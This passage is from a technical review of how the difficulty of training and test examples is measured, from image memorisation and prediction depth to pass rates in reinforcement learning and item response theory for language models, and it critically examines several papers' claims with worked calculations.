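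They also penalised networks for storing information about individual images. On the full ImageNet, the penalty raised accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. It lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, though by less once near-duplicates between the training and test images were replaced, and it did not help on small subsets of ImageNet. On a version of ImageNet with some classes deliberately made small, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 images. These results fit Feldman's claim that memorisation is useful where examples are scarce. The gain on the full ImageNet is harder to interpret, because penalising the last layer had moved memorisation into earlier layers. When Becker and colleagues penalised every layer, memorisation fell throughout the network but accuracy did not improve.

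### Prediction depth

Retraining treats the network as a black box. Baldock and colleagues instead looked inside a single trained network to find the layer at which it settles on a prediction. They compute the prediction depth of an image as follows:

1. Record the network's representation of every training image at the input, after successive layers and at the final output.
2. At each of these points, find the 30 training images whose representations are closest to that of the image in question, and take their most common label. This nearest-neighbour classifier is called a probe.
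3. Compare each probe's answer with the network's own final prediction.
4. Take the earliest layer from which all the probes agree with that prediction.

Suppose the network's final prediction is "bird" and the probes at layers 0 to 5 give aeroplane, bird, aeroplane, bird, bird, bird. The prediction depth is 3 rather than 1 because the probe at layer 2 gives aeroplane.

Prediction depth depends on the type of probe used. On CIFAR-10, a linear classifier could separate all the training images by class after the first convolution of VGG16, so linear probes would have made every training image look easy. Prediction depth does not use the recorded label, so it also applies to unlabelled images.

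Measuring prediction depth takes one training run, plus the neighbour searches. The comparison of images in and out of the training set described earlier took 250 runs for each combination of dataset and architecture, which gave about 25 held-out measurements per image.

Images with low prediction depth also tended to be learned early in training. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, depth correlated at −0.70 with the logarithm of the output margin (here the gap between the two largest logits) and at −0.69 with the logarithm of the input margin (the smallest change to the pixels that would alter the prediction).

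Prediction depth tracks how consistently networks classify an image more closely than whether they classify it correctly. When a held-out image had a low depth, networks trained on different subsets nearly always gave it the same class. That class was usually right, but for some images they all chose the same wrong one. Even the depth measured in a single network predicted how far 24 others would agree.

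All these scores vary with architecture, though less between similar designs. Jiang and colleagues found correlations above 0.91 between consistency scores from an Inception network and those from three other convolutional networks. Feldman and Zhang found that memorisation scores differed more between architectures whose accuracies differed more. Baldock and colleagues' comparison of architectures, mentioned earlier, showed the same pattern for prediction depth.

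It is less clear whether language models use more layers for harder problems. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that early layers are enough for easy predictions such as function words, while recalling facts and reasoning take later ones. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found no such pattern in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. They averaged the layer numbers, weighting each layer by its effect on later computation, and the result did not rise with the difficulty level of MATH problems or with the number of reasoning steps in a question. Both findings can be true, since the first concerns when the model's prediction of the next token stops changing and the second concerns which layers contribute to the tokens after it. But the second is a reason not to assume that a hard problem will have a high prediction depth.

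### Difficulty in training and difficulty when held out

The depth of an image often changed when it moved in or out of the training set, as with the flying birds and ostriches described earlier. Baldock and colleagues therefore treat the two depths as separate kinds of difficulty. Combining them gives four extreme types:

| Depth when held out | Depth in training | Type | Examples among CIFAR-10 birds |
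|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Easy | Small garden birds |
| Low | High | Looks like a different class | Birds in flight against a blue sky |
| High | Low | Ambiguous unless the label is given | Ostriches |
| High | High | Ambiguous | Unclear photographs, rare subgroups |

Mislabelled images belong in the second row. The network readily assigns them to a class when they are held out, but does not easily connect them with other images that share their recorded label. Ostriches are also likely to be misclassified when held out, so both types can have high memorisation scores. The score depends only on whether the predictions are right, not on how difficult the label was to fit.

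Kwok and colleagues found that a single underlying factor explained most of the variation among difficulty scores. They scored only training examples, so their result does not rule out a second kind of difficulty for held-out examples.

For the third type, the network's early layers can be more reliable than its final answer. Baldock and colleagues took the 100 held-out images that best fitted this type and replaced the network's predictions with those of the probe at layer 4, which raised accuracy from 25% to 98%. But they had chosen the images partly by their prediction depth when the network was trained on them with their labels, so this method cannot identify such images in unlabelled data.

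The two depths also do not solve the problem Feldman identified, because corrupted photographs and members of rare subgroups both fall into the fourth type.

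## Pass rates and item response theory for language models

Feldman and Zhang needed 2,000 training runs to estimate memorisation for ImageNet. Pretraining a large language model that many times would be too expensive, so Wu considers scores based on repeated training impractical for these models. Wu also considers the formal measure that Zhu and colleagues proposed impractical for them. Most scores for language models use the loss, perplexity, the length of a text or its reasoning, or the results of other models.

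Loss and perplexity measure how well a model predicts a particular text. But a mathematics problem has many correct solutions, and a model that gives the textbook's solution a low probability may still solve the problem another way. When a program can check the answers, researchers can have the model try each problem several times and count its successes.

### The pass rate

The pass rate p of a problem is the probability that an answer sampled from the model is correct. To estimate it, one samples K answers and divides the number of correct ones by K. This needs no training and no worked solution, only a way to check the answer. The estimate has a standard error of

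√(p(1 − p)/K).

If a model's true pass rate on a problem is 0.5, the standard error of the estimated rate is about 0.09 with 32 samples and 0.18 with eight. Small samples can also make a problem the model sometimes solves look like one it can't solve. If the true rate is 0.05, all 32 answers will be wrong 19% of the time.

These errors matter most when researchers use a pass-rate threshold to split problems into easy and hard. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, re-examined a claim that some problems are "unlearnable", meaning that a model occasionally solves them but hardly improves on them in training. They tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 1,023 MATH problems and counted a problem as hard if its pass rate was at most 0.1. They measured the agreement between two sets of hard problems as the number of problems in both sets divided by the number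 in at least one. With 8 to 16 samples per problem, agreement was only 0.63 to 0.73, and they project that reaching 0.90 would take 242 samples.

Most of the disagreement came from sampling. Two evaluations of the same saved model, with 32 samples per problem, had an agreement of 0.80, not much higher than the 0.75 between separately trained models. The rule for combining runs mattered even more. From the same 292 candidates, one rule selected 74 "unlearnable" problems and another selected 228. Models did improve on the problems the original study called unlearnable, at about a third of the rate for the learnable group, so "slow to learn" describes these problems better.

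### Learning from checked answers

Pass rates have become especially important in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a language model learns from answers that a program can check. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each problem, it works as follows:

1. Sample a group of G answers from the current model.
2. Give each answer i a reward rᵢ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
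3. Compute each answer's advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).
4. Adjust the parameters to make answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. Some versions don't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are 0.75 and −0.25.

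If all the answers are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. For a group of eight, this happens with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

| Pass rate | Variance of the reward | Probability that eight answers give no signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.008 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.92 |

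The variance in the table is p(1 − p). A reward of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so the mean of the squared reward is p, and subtracting the squared mean, p², leaves p − p². Replacing p with 1 − p changes neither column, so very easy problems are as uninformative as very hard ones.

### The argument for medium difficulty

Without the division by the standard deviation, the average squared advantage is proportional to p(1 − p), so problems with a pass rate of 0.5 give the strongest signal. With the division, the average squared advantage is exactly 1 in every group with mixed results, whether one answer in eight is correct or four are. Medium problems then give a stronger signal only because they produce mixed groups more often, and this difference nearly disappears when groups are large. With 64 answers, even a problem with a pass rate of 0.1 gives a mixed group 99.9% of the time.

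Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, offer a more formal argument. They consider training that maximises reward minus a penalty, β times the model's divergence from its starting point. For a problem with pass rate p, the divergence between the starting model and the best possible model under this objective is

D = log(1 − p + p e^(1/β)) − p/β.

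They state that D is always at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), an expression that is largest at p = 0.5. This is false, because at p = 0.5 and β = 1, D is 0.120 and the supposed lower bound is 0.125. The expression approximates D well when β is large, but with a smaller penalty D is largest for harder problems, at a pass rate of about 0.42 when β = 1 and about 0.10 when β = 0.1.

Even a correct bound would not show that training on medium problems produces the best final model. D describes how much the model can change on one problem, but not how quickly training makes that change or whether it helps with other problems.

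The experiments by Bae and colleagues are better evidence. At each training step, they discarded problems with very high or very low pass rates and sampled others until the batch was full. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this filtering raised average results on five mathematics benchmarks by 4.2% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 4.5% for one with 7 billion. Training with the filter also overtook ordinary GRPO in less than half as many updates.

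A model can't learn from the hardest problems if they are discarded. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) instead reformulates problems that the model never answers correctly, then raises the difficulty as the model improves. Up to 18.9% of the hard problems became solvable during training, compared with 1–4% for earlier methods.

### Moving from medium to harder problems

A problem's pass rate changes as the model trains. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and collected 32 answers to each of 1,495 training problems at each of 14 checkpoints. The mean pass rate rose from 0.66 to 0.80. The ranking of the problems changed less, with a correlation of 0.81 between start and finish. But of the 270 problems with starting pass rates between 0.375 and 0.625, only 56 were in that band at the end.

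They also report that pass rates on individual problems drifted a great deal, with an average gap of 0.28 between the highest and lowest. Sampling error could explain most of this gap. If a problem's true pass rate stayed at 0.5, the highest and lowest of 14 estimates would differ by about 0.30 on average. The rise in the mean pass rate is much more reliable because it averages over all the problems.

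Li and colleagues then tested whether sticking to medium problems works best. One version of GRPO trained only on problems that the current model answered correctly in three to five of eight attempts. A staged version started with easier problems and moved to a harder band whenever progress on a separate set of problems stalled. The table gives average accuracy on the GSM8K test over three runs.

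| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| No selection by difficulty | 0.644 |
| Fixed order from easy to hard, based on initial pass rates | 0.652 |
| Medium band throughout (3–5 of 8 correct) | 0.645 |
| Staged, at the best point in a harder band (2–4 correct) | 0.659 |
| Staged, after 100 more updates in the hardest band (1–3 correct) | 0.641 |

Training on medium problems throughout gave almost the same accuracy as no selection, even though these problems have the highest reward variance. In all three runs, moving to the harder band gave better accuracy, and moving to even harder problems lowered it. A lack of signal cannot explain the decline, because a group with one to three correct answers out of eight always contains both correct and incorrect answers.

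The harder band scored 1.4 percentage points higher than the medium one, a difference of about 19 of the test's 1,319 questions. The comparison favours the other methods, because their figures are the best test results at any point in training, while the staged version's checkpoint was chosen without using the test. But the staged version also trained on easier problems first and had fewer problems to draw on, so the harder band may not account for the whole advantage. The study covers only one small model and one dataset.

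### The Rasch model

A pass rate describes a problem's difficulty for one model. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, combines results from many models. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each language model j an ability θⱼ and each question i a difficulty bᵢ. The probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − bᵢ)).

A model has an even chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability. The table shows two invented models and three invented questions.

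| | Difficulty −1 | Difficulty 1 | Difficulty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with ability 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Model with ability 2 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

Fitting the Rasch model means finding the abilities and difficulties that best explain the observed answers. Only the differences between these values have meaning, because adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change any of the probabilities.

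*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) prefers item response theory to average failure rates because a question's difficulty should depend on the capability of the models that fail it. But when every model answers every question, a question's fitted difficulty in the Rasch model depends only on how many models get it right, so it ranks questions in the same order as failure rate does. The fitted difficulties do help when models have answered different questions. A two-parameter version also lets questions differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones, so fitted difficulty also depends on which models answer correctly.

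The Rasch model also cannot explain the reversal that Deshmukh and colleagues found between MATH and SciKnowEval, because it gives a more able language model a better chance of success on every question. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) handles such cases by giving each language model and each question a position in a shared space. The distance between them affects the predicted chance of success, so a question's difficulty can differ between models.

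### Human difficulty and model difficulty

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, fitted the Rasch model to public leaderboard results on six datasets of questions about science, mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. Each dataset had results from between 4,354 and 5,870 language models. The accuracy of Qwen3 models, which were newer and not used in the fitting, also fell steadily as the fitted difficulty of the questions rose.

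These difficulties had little to do with human measures such as school grade, expert ratings or the length of the question. The strongest correlations were 0.56 with answer length on MATH and 0.49 with the number of reasoning steps on GSM8K. On MATH, the correlation with the number of reasoning steps was −0.08.

Language models are only moderately accurate when asked to judge difficulty directly. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) asked language models to sort 1,443 questions from a college admission test into easy, medium and hard. GPT-4.1 did best of these, with an agreement score of 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. ConvBERT, a much smaller model trained on questions with known difficulty, reached 0.63. All the language models did badly on hard questions, and the newer GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty.

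### Whether to train on easy or hard data

Kordi and colleagues divided each dataset into ten equal bins by difficulty. They fine-tuned seven Qwen and Llama models on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. Accuracy usually improved most on bins close in difficulty to the training bin. The gains shrank as the gap widened, and accuracy sometimes fell below the original model's. After training on the easiest bin of MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, Qwen2.5-14B improved on nearby bins, but its accuracy dropped quickly from the middle of the difficulty range upwards. Training on the hardest bins of BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, lowered the same model's accuracy on easy questions.

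Some of these results are noisy. The smallest dataset has 756 questions, so each bin has about 76, and an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points. The hardest bins may also contain questions with wrong answer keys, since nearly every model would be marked wrong on them.

The results contrast with those of Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They trained language models on easy or hard questions, or put a few worked examples in the prompt, then tested them on hard questions. Their main measure compares the gain from easy data with the gain from hard data:

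(accuracy with easy data − accuracy with no data) / (accuracy with hard data − accuracy with no data).

The measure is the share of the improvement from training on hard data that a model also gets from training on easy data. If a model gets 50% of hard questions right without further training, 58% after training on easy data and 60% after training on hard data, the measure is 80%. For Llama-2-70B, a 2023 model, it was usually between 70% and 100%. Easy data was better than hard data when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. The researchers suggest that a few easy examples are enough to bring out knowledge the model gained in pretraining.

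Kordi and colleagues think such studies overestimated transfer because human difficulty does not isolate the questions that are hard for models. This can only partly explain the disagreement, because Hase and colleagues got similar results with a difficulty measure based on models' losses. The studies also used different baselines. One compared easy training data with hard data, and the other compared trained models with untrained ones. If hard data barely helps, easy data can match it without helping much either. Both studies found that transfer is weaker when the gap in difficulty is large. When Hase and colleagues tested on university science questions, their measure of transfer was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

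Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, reached the opposite conclusion for GRPO. They estimated pass rates on GSM8K from five answers per problem and trained models on different tenths of the dataset. The table shows the gains in test accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Easiest tenth | Medium tenth | Random tenth | Hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
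| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 40.3 |

For the first three models, training on the hardest problems beat training on the easiest by a wide margin, but beat training on random ones by only 1 to 5 points. The pattern arises because GRPO gets a learning signal from a problem only when the model's sampled answers are mixed, with some right and some wrong. For Qwen3-4B, the hardest problems gave mixed results in 34% of training steps, compared with 4% for the easiest. Llama-3.1-8B started with much lower accuracy, so even its easiest tenth gave mixed results in 21% of steps, and the choice of problems mattered much less. The "hardest" problems in this study were therefore ones that the models could often solve during training, rather than problems with a pass rate near zero.

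*Chart-RL* (2026) found a similar pattern in models trained with reinforcement learning to answer questions about charts. Training on hard tasks improved results on two benchmarks by 16.8% and 11.5%, while training on easy tasks lowered them by about 1%. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the model learns from a given answer, so an easy example still produces a gradient. The evidence that hard problems help in reinforcement learning is therefore a poor guide to choosing data for supervised fine-tuning.

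### Attempts and reasoning needed

*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) measures a problem's difficulty by the number of attempts that gives a 63% chance of at least one correct answer. For a pass rate p, this number is −1/ln(1 − p), which is about 1.4 at p = 0.5, 9.5 at p = 0.1 and 99.5 at p = 0.01. The measure ranks problems in the same order of difficulty as the pass rate does but spreads out the hard ones.

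A model's pass rate on a problem depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampled answers are. At temperature zero, a model always gives the same answer, so its pass rate is either 0 or 1. Orly and colleagues found problems that a model always failed at temperature zero but solved easily with a little randomness. They therefore define a problem's overall difficulty by the temperature at which the model needs the fewest attempts to solve it.

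Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, measure the shortest reasoning a model needs to answer correctly. They split a model's written reasoning into steps, make the model answer after each step, and record the first step at which it is right. Many problems in visual reasoning benchmarks needed no written reasoning, even though the models wrote many steps, so the total length of the reasoning is a poor measure of difficulty. Because the new measure takes the first success among many forced answers, a lucky guess can make a hard problem look easy.

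## Attempts at a formal definition of learning difficulty

A pass rate estimates the chance that one model answers one problem correctly. Most other difficulty scores come without a definition of the quantity they estimate. In 2022, Zhu and colleagues proposed what they believed was the first formal definition of easy and hard examples. They started from Arpit and colleagues' idea that simple patterns explain the easier examples. If that is right, a simple model should be enough for an easy example, and a hard example should need a more complex model.

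### The best complexity for one example

Take a network of fixed design and a setting λ that controls how complex the trained model becomes, such as the number of epochs or the strength of a penalty on large parameters. Let T be a random training set, f(x; T, λ) the trained model's prediction for x, and m some measure of a model's complexity. The definition uses two averages over T:

c(λ) = E_T[ m(f(·; T, λ)) ]

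Err(x, λ) = E_T[ ℓ(y, f(x; T, λ)) ].

The first is the expected complexity at setting λ, and the second is the expected loss on the example (x, y). Now choose the λ that makes the expected loss on this one example as small as possible, and call it λ\*ₓ. The difficulty of the example is the complexity at that setting:

LD(x) = c(λ\*ₓ).

Minimising the average error over all examples gives a best complexity c\* for the whole distribution. An example is easy if LD(x)/c\* is at most 1 and hard if it is greater. If c\* is 10, an example predicted best by a model of complexity 6 is easy, and one predicted best by a model of complexity 15 is hard. Unlike most scores, the definition has a natural threshold, although Zhu and colleagues let users move it or add a second one to mark off a medium group.

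Difficulty depends on which setting gives the smallest error, not on how large that error is. An example with a large error at every setting is still easy if a simple model gives the smallest of those errors.

### Bias and variance

The idea that there is one best complexity comes from a standard result in statistics. Write f̄ for the average prediction over all training sets. With squared loss,

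E_T[(y − f)²] = (y − f̄)² + E_T[(f̄ − f)²].

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. If the label is 1 and three models predict 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, then f̄ is 0.7, the squared bias is 0.09 and the variance is 0.027, which add up to the average squared error of 0.117. In the textbook account, a simple model has high bias because it is too rigid to fit the true pattern, while a complex model has high variance because it fits chance features of its training set. Error therefore falls and then rises as complexity grows.

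In the textbook account, as a model becomes more complex, its bias falls, its variance rises, and its error, averaged over the whole distribution, has one minimum. Zhu and colleagues assume that the same holds for each single example, and they support this with a regression experiment. They fitted tenth-degree polynomials to noisy points from the curve y = 3 − sin(3x)/x, using ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. They used nine penalty strengths and 40 training sets for each. They measured complexity as the sum of the squared coefficients, with more weight on higher powers of x. They sampled some parts of the curve more heavily than others to create easy and hard regions.

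| Range of x | Training points | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.5 | 100 | 0.018 |
| 1.5 to 3.5 | 50 | 0.025 |
| 3.5 to 5 | 25 | 0.05 |

Bias fell and variance rose with complexity in all three regions. But these are averages over each region, so individual points could behave differently. The errors must also have been measured from the noise-free curve, because the noise alone would have added more than 1 to each. The experiment therefore doesn't test the assumption on examples with wrong labels.

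### Testing the assumptions

The assumption about bias looks weakest for wrong labels. For example, if a photograph of a bird is labeled "dog" and is not in the training set, the better a model is, the less probability it gives to "dog". The figures below are invented.

| Complexity of the model | Average probability of "dog" | Loss on the recorded label |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Medium | 0.10 | 2.30 |
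| High | 0.01 | 4.61 |

As the model improves, its average prediction moves away from the mislabelled photograph's recorded label, so bias rises with complexity. The simplest model therefore has the lowest error, and the definition classifies the photograph as easy. If the photograph had been in the training set, a complex model could have memorised its label, and the definition might have classified it as hard. But a training set drawn at random from a large population will almost never contain that photograph. The definition therefore classifies a typical mislabelled example as easy, although Zhu and colleagues list wrong labels among the main causes of difficulty. Jiang and colleagues observed something similar when they increased the amount of data instead of model complexity. Networks trained on larger sets were more likely to misclassify some ambiguous images.

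The assumption about variance has a known exception. In double descent, error falls, rises and then falls again as a network grows, because variance peaks and then declines. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that variance stops rising in some studies, and reply that those studies changed the network's design while theirs keeps it fixed. This does not fully answer the objection, because double descent can also appear when a network of fixed design trains for more epochs, and they vary complexity partly by changing the number of epochs. If the most complex setting gave the lowest error on every example, all examples would have the same difficulty and none would be hard.

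The definition also needs a measure of complexity, and Zhu and colleagues say that no agreed one exists. The choice of measure matters little when only one setting is adjusted, because every measure that rises with that setting ranks the examples in the same order. But it can change the ranking when several settings vary together, such as the learning rate and the number of epochs.

Zhu and colleagues cannot compute the best complexity, so they use error in its place. In the journal version, they justify this with three positive correlations: between difficulty and lowest error, between difficulty and best complexity, and between lowest error and best complexity. They define difficulty as the best complexity, so the second correlation holds automatically and the other two are the same claim. They support that claim with the regression example and a list of earlier studies, and leave the proof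 to future work.

A small calculation shows that the claim can fail even when bias and variance behave as the theory assumes. Suppose that the true value is 1 in both a common group and a rare one, and that measurements have a noise variance of 1. The model predicts a times the average of each group's training examples, with the same a between 0 and 1 for both groups. A larger a makes the model more complex. For a group with n training examples, the squared error is

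(1 − a)² + a²/n,

which is lowest at a = n/(n + 1), where it equals 1/(n + 1).

| Group | Training examples | Best a | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Rare | 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The rare group has twenty times the error but does best with a simpler model, because its average is too noisy to trust fully. The definition therefore counts it as the easier group. If ridge regression does the shrinking instead, as in Zhu and colleagues' own example, the same penalty is best for both groups, so the definition rates them as equally difficult despite the gap in error.

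### The GELD score

The practical score that came out of this work is GELD, short for generalisation error-based learning difficulty. It works as follows:

1. Split the training set at random into M parts.
2. Train M models, each on all the parts but one, and use validation data to choose when to stop.
3. Record the class probabilities that each model gives to every training example.
4. Repeat with K different splits, so that every example has MK predictions.
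5. Combine the predictions p into a score:

p̄ = exp[ (1/MK) Σ log p ]

bias = ℓ(y, p̄)

variance = (1/MK) Σ ℓ(p̄, p)

GELD = bias + μ × variance.

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy, which is −log p for a known label, and μ is normally 1. GELD uses the same training settings for every example instead of searching for the ones that suit each example. Its score uses neither the complexity nor the minimum in the definition.

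Because p̄ is a geometric mean, the bias term equals the mean loss exactly, so it already contains the whole expected error. The variance term, as Zhu and colleagues print it, is the entropy of p̄, which is positive even when all the models agree. Suppose two models give the label of a two-class example probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, and two other models both give it 0.6. The mean loss is 0.51 for both pairs, but the "variance" is 0.65 for the pair that disagrees and 0.67 for the pair that agrees. GELD is therefore better understood as mean loss plus a penalty for unconfident predictions.

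Most of the predictions also come from models trained on the example. With K = 5 and M = 6, the values in the main experiments, only 5 of each example's 30 predictions are held out. In the invented memorisation figures used earlier, networks predict the wrong label of S 96% of the time after training on S and 4% of the time otherwise. That label would match 81% of GELD's predictions for S, compared with 88% for the borderline example Q. Early stopping limits memorisation, so such gaps are probably wider in practice.

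Zhu and colleagues tested GELD mainly as a detector of wrong labels. In one test they changed a share of the labels in CIFAR-10, always switching a given class to the same similar class, and told each method how many images to flag. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. O2U-Net, an earlier method, averages the loss while the network moves from underfitting to overfitting.

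| Method | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELD | 97.5% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| O2U-Net | 92.3% | 80.8% | 33.7% |
| Mean loss, last 100 epochs | 81.4% | 79.2% | 52.0% |
| Loss at one epoch | 76.7% | 76.1% | 50.5% |

GELD clearly does best, but its last figure, 95.8%, is puzzling. When 60% of the birds have the same wrong label, that label is the dominant pattern, so a network should learn it, and the correctly labelled birds should be the hard examples. O2U-Net's score fits this. A method that flags 60% of the images when 60% are mislabelled cannot score below 33.3%, and O2U-Net is close enough to that minimum that it must have flagged almost every correctly labelled image. Zhu and colleagues used the correctly labelled test images as validation data, which may have helped GELD, but this hardly seems enough to explain its score.

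Another test was to find the photographs on which human ratings vary most. When 60% of the photographs were targets, GELD scored 79.1% and plain loss scored 30.2%. The same lower limit of 33.3% applies, so the 30.2% can't be right. On Clothing-1M, which has real labeling errors, removing the 10% of images with the highest GELD scores gave 82.9% accuracy, compared with a published 82.4% for O2U-Net.

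These tests check whether GELD finds wrong labels and disputed photographs, which it may do well even if the definition is incorrect. In the journal version, Zhu and colleagues say they have not established a direct theoretical link between the definition and the four causes of difficulty they consider: noise, class size, margin and uncertainty. GELD also needs 30 trained networks, which took 11 hours on one graphics card for CIFAR-10.

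### Expected error as a universal measure

A second proposal, which shares two researchers with the first, avoids the problem of complexity by leaving complexity out of the definition. In *Understanding Difficulty-based Sample Weighting with a Universal Difficulty Measure*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2022) define an example's difficulty as its expected loss over random training sets. They call this measure universal because, they argue, it responds to all four causes. Their results hold under the following conditions.

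| Cause | Effect on expected error | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the input | Error rises | The disturbance is very small and lowers the models' average output for the recorded class. If it raises that output, error falls |
| Wrong label | Error rises on average | Models classify the original example correctly more than half the time |
| Small class | Average error is higher than in a large class | The largest class is more than 2.72 times the size of the smallest, and the classifier is close to the best possible |
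| Small margin | Error rises as the true margin shrinks | Margins over random training sets follow a normal distribution centred on the true margin, with equal variances |
| Disagreement between models | Error may rise or fall | None, since they prove no single direction |

The condition on wrong labels is easy to check with two classes. If models get an example right 30% of the time, its error rate is 70%, and flipping the label lowers that rate to 30%. A wrong label therefore makes an example easier if the models usually got it wrong under the correct label.

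The result on margins is the most informative of the set. With the exponential loss e^(−margin), an average margin μ and a variance σ², the expected error is

err = e^(−μ + σ²/2).

An example with a margin of 2 and a variance of 3 has an error of 0.61, while an example half as far from the boundary, with a variance of 0.2, has an error of 0.41. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the common belief that examples near the boundary are the hard ones is not completely correct, and the formula supports their conclusion.

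It depends on a strong assumption, though, because centring the normal distribution on the true margin means that the average model has no bias. Zhou and colleagues checked the distribution's shape on real networks and found no significant departure from normality, but that does not show where the distribution is centred.

The difficulty ranking can also reverse when the loss function changes. Most models misclassify an example whose average margin is −1. If one such example has a margin with a standard deviation of 0.5, its expected exponential loss is 3.1 and 98% of models get it wrong. If another has a standard deviation of 2, its expected loss is 20.1 but only 69% of models get it wrong. The second example is therefore much harder by expected loss but easier by expected error rate. This makes the measure less universal than the paper's title suggests.

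Zhou and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, error rose with disagreement between models for some images and fell for others. They explain that models can agree on a wrong answer for a very noisy example, which gives it low uncertainty and high error.

Even where the conditions hold, the propositions show only that expected error rises or falls as predicted when one cause of difficulty changes, and other measures might do the same. Because expected error responds to every cause, it can't distinguish a mislabelled example from a rare one, which is the distinction that matters most when deciding whether to discard an example.

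### Instance hardness

Expected error was not a new idea in 2022. Smith, Martinez and Giraud-Carrier (2014), in *An Instance Level Analysis of Data Complexity*, had defined the hardness of an example as one minus the probability that a trained model gives to its label. To make the result depend less on one learner, they averaged over a set L of learning algorithms:

hardness(x, y) = 1 − (1/|L|) Σⱼ p(y | x, gⱼ),

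where gⱼ is the model that algorithm j produces. They chose the set with some care. They measured how often each pair of 20 common algorithms made different predictions, grouped the similar ones, and took one from each group. This left nine, including a neural network, a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour method and naive Bayes. All the predictions came from ten-fold cross-validation, repeated five times, so the models had never trained on the examples they were judging.

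Across 64 datasets with more than 190,000 examples, at least half of the nine algorithms misclassified 17.5% of the examples, and all nine misclassified 2.3%. To find out why, Smith and colleagues computed simple properties of each example, such as the share of its nearest neighbours that belong to other classes and the size of its own class. Overlap between classes had the strongest influence on hardness. They also note that an outlier is not necessarily hard, because it may lie far from all other examples but well on its own side of the boundary.

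This definition makes fewer theoretical claims than the later ones and has fewer steps that can fail. Its weakness is that the results depend on the choice of algorithms. Smith and colleagues accept that another set would give somewhat different values, and expect the set to change as new algorithms come into use. Their nine algorithms predate most of deep learning, so their figures describe what was hard for the methods of that time. Paiva et al. (2022), in *Relating Instance Hardness to Classification Performance in a Dataset*, developed the approach into a software package that maps a dataset's examples in two dimensions by difficulty.

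### Pointwise usable information

A different approach, based on information theory, is to measure only the information about the label that a given family of models, V, can use (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021, *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*). Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much the text reveals about the label, does not account for a model's limits. For example, encrypting every sentence in a collection of reviews would not change the mutual information, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt the text, but it would make the labels far harder for a language model to predict.

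They fine-tune a model from the family twice. One copy, g′, sees the inputs. The other, g, sees an empty string in place of every input, so it can learn only how common each label is. The pointwise usable information of a held-out example, in bits, is

PVI = log₂ g′\[x\](y) − log₂ g\[empty\](y).

A high PVI means the example is easy. In a task with three equally common classes, g gives every label a probability of 1/3. If g′ gives the right label a probability of 0.9, the PVI is 1.43 bits. If g′ gives the right label only 0.05, the PVI is −2.74 bits, which means the prediction is worse with the input than without it.

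When classes are equally common, the second term is the same for every example, so PVI ranks examples exactly as held-out loss does. With unequal classes, the rankings can differ sharply. Suppose one class makes up 5% of the data and another makes up 95%. A rare-class example whose label gets a probability of 0.3 has a PVI of 2.58 bits, while a common-class example whose label gets 0.9 has a PVI of −0.08 bits. PVI ranks the rare-class example as easier, although the model misclassifies it, because its input raised the probability of the correct label from 0.05 to 0.3, while the other example's input lowered it from 0.95 to 0.9. Difficulty under PVI is how little the input helps the model, which is easy to confuse with the chance of an error.

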